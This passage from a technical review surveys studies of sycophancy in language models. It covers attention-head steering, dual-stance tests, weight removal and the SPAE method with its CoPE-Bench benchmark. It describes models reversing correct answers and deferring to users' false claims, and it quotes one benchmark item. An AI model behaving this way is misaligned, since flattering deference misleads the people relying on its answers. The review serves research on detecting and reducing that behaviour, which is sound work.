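| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The result for Llama is much stronger than the one for Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is right, Gemma went from reversing 35 of 86 correct first answers to reversing 31 of 90, a drop that could easily be chance. Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is unlikely to be chance. Even in Llama, a random vector in the same heads produced about a third of the reduction.

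The same arithmetic gives a rough check on whether steering prevented useful corrections. When challenged, Gemma corrected 19 wrong first answers without steering and 29 with it, while Llama corrected 20 without steering and 18 with it. Head steering therefore did not simply make the models keep their first answers. However, the user expressed doubt without giving evidence, so these corrections were second attempts at the question rather than responses to new information.

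Steering helped less on other question sets. On science questions from ARC, it lowered Gemma's reversal rate only from 52.4 to 51.5 percent and Llama's from 53.4 to 46.7 percent. On exam questions from MMLU, it lowered Llama's rate from 63.9 to 58.8 percent, and the system prompt did just as well at 58.3 percent.

Genadi and colleagues also tried steering Gemma along the truthful direction from Inference-Time Intervention. This made the model's first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in when the user doubted its answer. Answering correctly and resisting a user's doubt therefore seem to be partly separate, at least in this model.

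To see what the important heads attend to, the researchers compared the 32 heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. While the model wrote its apology and second answer, the high-accuracy heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the apology. The low-accuracy heads spread their attention more evenly over the dialogue.

Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the doubt. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they changed the heads' outputs and only observed where the heads attend. The attention pattern could also arise because the doubt and the apology are the most recent text, and any head that favours nearby tokens would attend to them. A direct test would be to reduce these heads' attention to the user's doubt and count the reversals.

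### Sycophancy or agreement in general

Fewer sycophantic answers can also mean that a model has become more disagreeable. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this by presenting both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks that cats are better than dogs in one conversation and that dogs are better than cats in the other. A model that agrees with both is following the user. A model that agrees 90 percent of the time that books are better than films may look sycophantic, but if it rejects the opposite claim, it has a stable preference.

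Buchan asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to play a friend in casual conversation and tested it on 25 topics. He built a difference-of-means vector from the model's states before agreeing and before disagreeing, and added it at layer 8. On the seven sycophantic topics, where the model had agreed with both sides, steering reduced agreement by 89 percent. It also reduced agreement with correct statements about settled facts, such as that the Earth is round. That drop was 20 percent across all such statements, and 14 percent in a comparison where agreement had started as high as on the sycophantic topics.

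The vector therefore affects agreement in general, but it reduces sycophantic agreement much more easily. The more readily the model had agreed with both sides of a topic, the more steering changed its answers, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones.

Buchan looked for an explanation in the model's internal states. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied mostly different directions, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. He suggests the difference may arise later, as the model generates its answer.

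A simpler explanation is that agreement rates near 100 percent hide how firmly the model agrees. If the log-odds of a "yes" are 4 for "cats are better than dogs" and 10 for "the Earth is round", the model says yes to the first claim 98 percent of the time and to the second almost always. A vector that lowers both log-odds by 5 leaves agreement at 27 percent for the first and 99 percent for the second. On this account, a fixed vector just makes the model less likely to agree, and agreement falls first on weakly supported opinions. Measuring log-odds instead of sampled answers would test this explanation.

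The prompt also mattered. Without the casual framing, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5 percent before steering, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Steering at half the main strength still cut agreement with correct facts from 100 to 70 percent. Leaving such a vector on in ordinary use would therefore make the model agree less with correct facts without meaningfully reducing sycophancy. The test covered only one model in full, since the same method barely steered Mistral 7B.

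### A shared basis for deference and updating

Buchan tests whether a model still agrees with true statements, while Shapira and colleagues test whether it still learns from good sources. They took exam questions that four frontier models could answer and added a sentence in which the user, a stranger, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool endorsed a wrong option. The models were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

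The models followed users somewhat more than strangers, and credible sources far more than users. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer hardly changed the effect of the user's claim, which is evidence against the view that factual sycophancy is mainly an attempt to win approval. The researchers argue that models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight.

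Some earlier results don't fit this account. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Attributing the same belief to someone else lowered agreement by 13.6 points on average. But their users stated their own level of expertise, whereas Shapira and colleagues varied outside sources and tested much more capable models.

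If deference and updating are the same process, reducing one should reduce the other. The two vary together across models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion would have corrected it, so Opus 5's apparent robustness was partly a reluctance to accept good corrections.

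The same happened when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy. They used two system prompts and, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, a steering vector. The drop in following the user correlated with the drop in following reliable sources (0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones). The steering vector contributed little to these correlations. On one typical test, it lowered Llama's reversals only from 57.4 to 55.0 percent. The correlations are therefore stronger evidence about prompts than about steering.

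A more direct test removed weights from the two open models. For a single weight w, setting it to zero changes the loss ℓ on a response by roughly

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w.

A large positive value means the response becomes less likely without that weight. The researchers averaged this value over 512 sycophantic responses and excluded weights that mattered for neutral questions and general instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-ranked weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

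On new questions, reversals fell from 57 to 38 percent in Llama and from 51 to 29 percent in Qwen, while general abilities stayed close to their original level. Useful updating also fell, although the examples used to choose the weights included no reliable sources. When Llama had a wrong answer and a reliable source gave the right one, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 6.14 before the removal and by only 2.86 after it. The effect of a user's false claim shrank less, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen, useful updating shrank by a quarter and the effect of a user's false claim by about two fifths.

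The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39 percent in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen were the same as before. By comparison, two selections based on different sycophantic examples shared 85 and 70 percent of their weights, respectively, and a selection based on recalling facts shared 1 percent or less. The mechanisms therefore overlap a good deal but are not identical, so there is some room to change one without changing the other.

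### Suppressing pressure and amplifying evidence

Shapira and colleagues did not test attention steering. Attention steering may have an advantage here because the user's opinion and the evidence usually appear in different words. Adding a fixed vector or removing a weight affects every claim the model processes, but an attention bias can reduce attention to one sentence and increase it to another.

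Also in October 2026, *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that does this, called SPAE. In a first run, the model copies out any words that state someone's opinion about the answer, and the shortest piece of supplied information that answers the question. Software then finds both passages in the prompt. In a second run, the model answers the original prompt while SPAE reduces its attention to the opinion and raises its attention to the information.

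Let s_P be the share of a head's attention on the pressure tokens and s_I the share on the evidence tokens. If aⱼ is a token's original weight, its new weight is

pressure: α aⱼ / Z

evidence: λ aⱼ / Z

other tokens: aⱼ / Z

where Z = 1 − (1 − α) s_P + (λ − 1) s_I makes the weights sum to one. The suppression factor α is fixed, at 0.3 in most of the main tests. SPAE sets λ separately for each head and position, as SpotLight does, to reach a target share. With typical settings, it raises the evidence's share by up to 50 percentage points but not above 70 percent.

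Suppose a head gives 20 percent of its attention to the user's opinion, 10 percent to the evidence and 70 percent to everything else. Suppressing the opinion lowers its share to 7 percent and raises the evidence to 12 percent. Amplifying the evidence then raises its share to 62 percent and lowers the opinion to 3 percent and everything else to 35 percent. The opinion's weight falls from twice that of the evidence to about a twentieth of it.

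This description applies fully to only two of the five models tested, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 4 26B. The other three, Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.8 27B, are hybrids that replace softmax attention in most layers with a running memory. A gate controls how strongly each token writes to that memory. SPAE partly closes the gate for pressure tokens and opens it further for evidence tokens. This directly changes what the model stores, so in those layers SPAE is closer to content steering.

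### The benchmark and the baselines

He and colleagues built a benchmark, CoPE-Bench, in which pressure and evidence can conflict. One question asks when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The model's own answer is 1995. The researchers edited a passage to support 1987, and the user adds that a professor "said quite clearly that the answer is 2010". Because the three answers differ, the response shows whether the model relied on memory, the passage or the user.

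Each question also appears by itself, with just a claim, with just a passage, and with a claim or passage that agrees with the correct answer. Half of the 300 test questions come with edited passages, and the other half come from TruthfulQA with a short note stating a false answer. Each model's score covers only the questions it answered correctly unaided, which ranged from 167 to 192 across models.

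The next table shows averages across the five models. "Follows the user" covers wrong claims with or without a conflicting passage, and "updates" covers conflicting passages with or without a wrong claim.

| Method | What it does | Follows the user (%) | Updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.9 | 51.3 |
| S2A | Rewrites the prompt before answering | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| CAD | Strengthens the context's effect on each word | 32.9 | 55.3 |
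| AdaCAD | Does the same with varying strength | 26.8 | 54.5 |
| CAA | Adds a steering vector | 22.9 | 51.2 |
| JuICE | Scales the outputs of selected heads | 20.7 | 52.4 |
| AutoPASTA | Applies PASTA to text the model selects | 25.7 | 61.4 |
| SPAE | Suppresses pressure and amplifies evidence | 6.8 | 62.1 |

Most of the rival methods showed the trade-off. S2A made models resist users but also ignore passages, and CAD made them follow both users and passages more. SPAE improved both scores in all five models, including the two without the memory layers. Following the user fell from 21.9 to 4.4 percent in Qwen2.5 14B and from 13.8 to 8.6 percent in Gemma 4, while updating rose by 13.0 and 8.6 points.

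He and colleagues' headline result is that models followed the user 18.8 points less with SPAE than with AutoPASTA. But AutoPASTA made models follow the user more than they did without steering, and SPAE's reduction relative to the unsteered models is 14.1 points. AutoPASTA updated nearly as well as SPAE, so SPAE's advantage over it comes almost entirely from suppressing the user's claim. When the prompt contained a claim and no passage, AutoPASTA raised the rate at which Qwen3.5 9B followed the user from 26 to 43 percent, perhaps because the claim was then the obvious thing to emphasize.

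The comparison with steering vectors is weak. For Qwen3.5 9B, the researchers defined the vector as sycophantic minus truthful and then searched for the best layer and strength. They ended up with a positive strength, which pushes toward sycophancy, and the model followed users more often. A vector tuned to reduce sycophancy might have done better.

Choosing the right tokens was essential. When He and colleagues applied SPAE at the same strength to the same number of random tokens, Qwen3.5 9B followed the user 30 percent of the time and updated 42 percent of the time. Both results were worse than with no steering.

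The results also fit the competition test, which predicts that reweighting matters most when the prompt contains rival sources. SPAE raised updating by about 5 points on average when the prompt contained only a passage, and by 16 when it also contained a conflicting claim. SPAE settled the conflict between the two parts of the prompt but did little about the conflict between the prompt and what the model had learned. In Qwen3.5 9B, it hardly changed how often the model gave its memorized answer when the conflicting claim was present (25.3 percent compared with 25.8).

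### The trade-off in dialogue

He and colleagues also ran a version in which the model answers first and the user then adds a claim, a passage or both. They compared SPAE with head steering like that of Genadi and colleagues, and with their own implementation of a method by Ma and colleagues. That method builds one direction for yielding to users and another for updating on information, removes the overlap between them, and steers away from yielding and toward updating. They also tried different system prompts. The table shows percentages averaged across the five models.

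| Method | Claim alone: follows user | Passage alone: updates | Both: follows user | Both: updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 78.7 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| Prompt to think independently | 17.3 | 68.2 | 17.4 | 32.5 |
| Prompt to use information but not beliefs | 24.2 | 83.8 | 21.3 | 51.4 |
| Head steering | 32.9 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| Separate yielding and updating directions | 34.6 | 78.3 | 30.3 | 37.8 |
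| SPAE | 23.7 | 76.5 | 10.2 | 64.6 |

The prompt to think independently reproduces the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues describe. It halved how often models followed a bare claim but lowered updating on a passage by 10 points. The other prompt, which told models to answer from supplied information and disregard reports of what someone believes, reduced sycophancy and increased updating. So even a prompt can avoid the trade-off if it tells the model what to resist and what to accept. The prompts in Shapira and colleagues' correlations mentioned only the user.

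SPAE clearly outperformed the more specific prompt only when the user supplied both a claim and a passage. It did no better with a claim alone and worse with a passage alone. Three of the five models updated on a passage alone less often with SPAE than without steering. Nobody seems to have combined SPAE with the prompt.

Head steering barely changed anything, whereas it had a large effect in Llama 3.2 3B. He and colleagues chose the head steering settings on Qwen3.5 9B and reused them on the other models, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. The users in their experiment also proposed a specific wrong answer, while those in the original experiment only expressed doubt.

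### Telling pressure from evidence

Reweighting by token can avoid the trade-off without contradicting Shapira and colleagues' account. If one mechanism handles every claim in the prompt, removing part of it weakens updating on all of them. SPAE leaves the mechanism in place and changes how much of each claim reaches it, which requires the claims to have been labelled already.

In CoPE-Bench, the model labels the pressure and evidence itself, and it makes mistakes. Qwen3.5 9B marked some text as pressure in every prompt that contained a user's claim. In prompts with only a conflicting passage, it marked some text as evidence 90 percent of the time and wrongly marked text as pressure 7 percent of the time. It marked evidence in only 78 percent of prompts that contained both a conflicting passage and a user's claim. Such errors could explain some of the lost updating in dialogue. Replacing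 the model's labels with the benchmark's own improved the balance between updating and following the user in four of the five models, by 6 points in Qwen3.5 9B.

A harder problem is deciding what the labels should mean. SPAE's instructions count "my teacher said X" as pressure, and the Hall of Fame example suppresses a professor's statement. Shapira and colleagues treat a professor as a reliable source that a model should often believe, so a model running SPAE would probably do badly on that part of their test. CoPE-Bench counts an unsigned note with a false answer as evidence and rewards the model for adopting that answer.

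In every conflict in the benchmark, the supplied text is false and the model's original answer is true. This makes updating easy to measure, but the score reflects whether the model obeys a rule about which text to trust, not whether it has good judgment. The benchmark has no cases where the user is right and the passage is wrong. SPAE would amplify a mistaken document just as it would a sound one.

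Labels are also hard to apply when a sentence is both a user's claim and a report of evidence, as in "I looked it up, and the tool says 2010." Shapira and colleagues found that such a report moved most models nearly as much as a result from the tool itself. Users also give reasons, which may be good or bad. When a user argued for a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 90 percent of the time before the weights were removed and 55 percent after. To handle these cases, the model would have to evaluate the argument, and changing how much attention the argument gets doesn't do that.

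Suppression matters most when the user is right. In Qwen3.5 9B, masking the pressure tokens completely lowered the rate of following the user to 1.9 percent. But when the user endorsed the correct answer, it also lowered accuracy, from 97.3 percent without steering to 92.9 percent. At the chosen α of 0.3, accuracy in that case was 97.8 percent. Partial suppression leaves the user some influence, which is sensible when the labels are unreliable.

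Completely suppressing the user's claim also has nearly the same effect as deleting it. On 55 short questions where the user endorsed the right answer, Qwen3.5 9B gave exactly the same reply in 52 cases whether SPAE masked the claim or the researchers deleted it. This suggests a simpler baseline that deletes the text the model has labelled as pressure and puts the evidence in bold, but the comparison doesn't include it. S2A comes closest, but it rewrites the whole prompt and apparently loses useful context.

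Steering value vectors can also target selected tokens. An operator could shrink the value vectors of the user's claim and enlarge those of the evidence, as Zeng and colleagues did with conflicting instructions. SPAE's memory gates already do something similar in the hybrid models. The fixed vectors in these experiments may have failed because they treated every claim alike, not because they changed content. Applying SPAE's labels to attention weights in one run and to value vectors in another, using a model with only softmax attention, would distinguish between these explanations.
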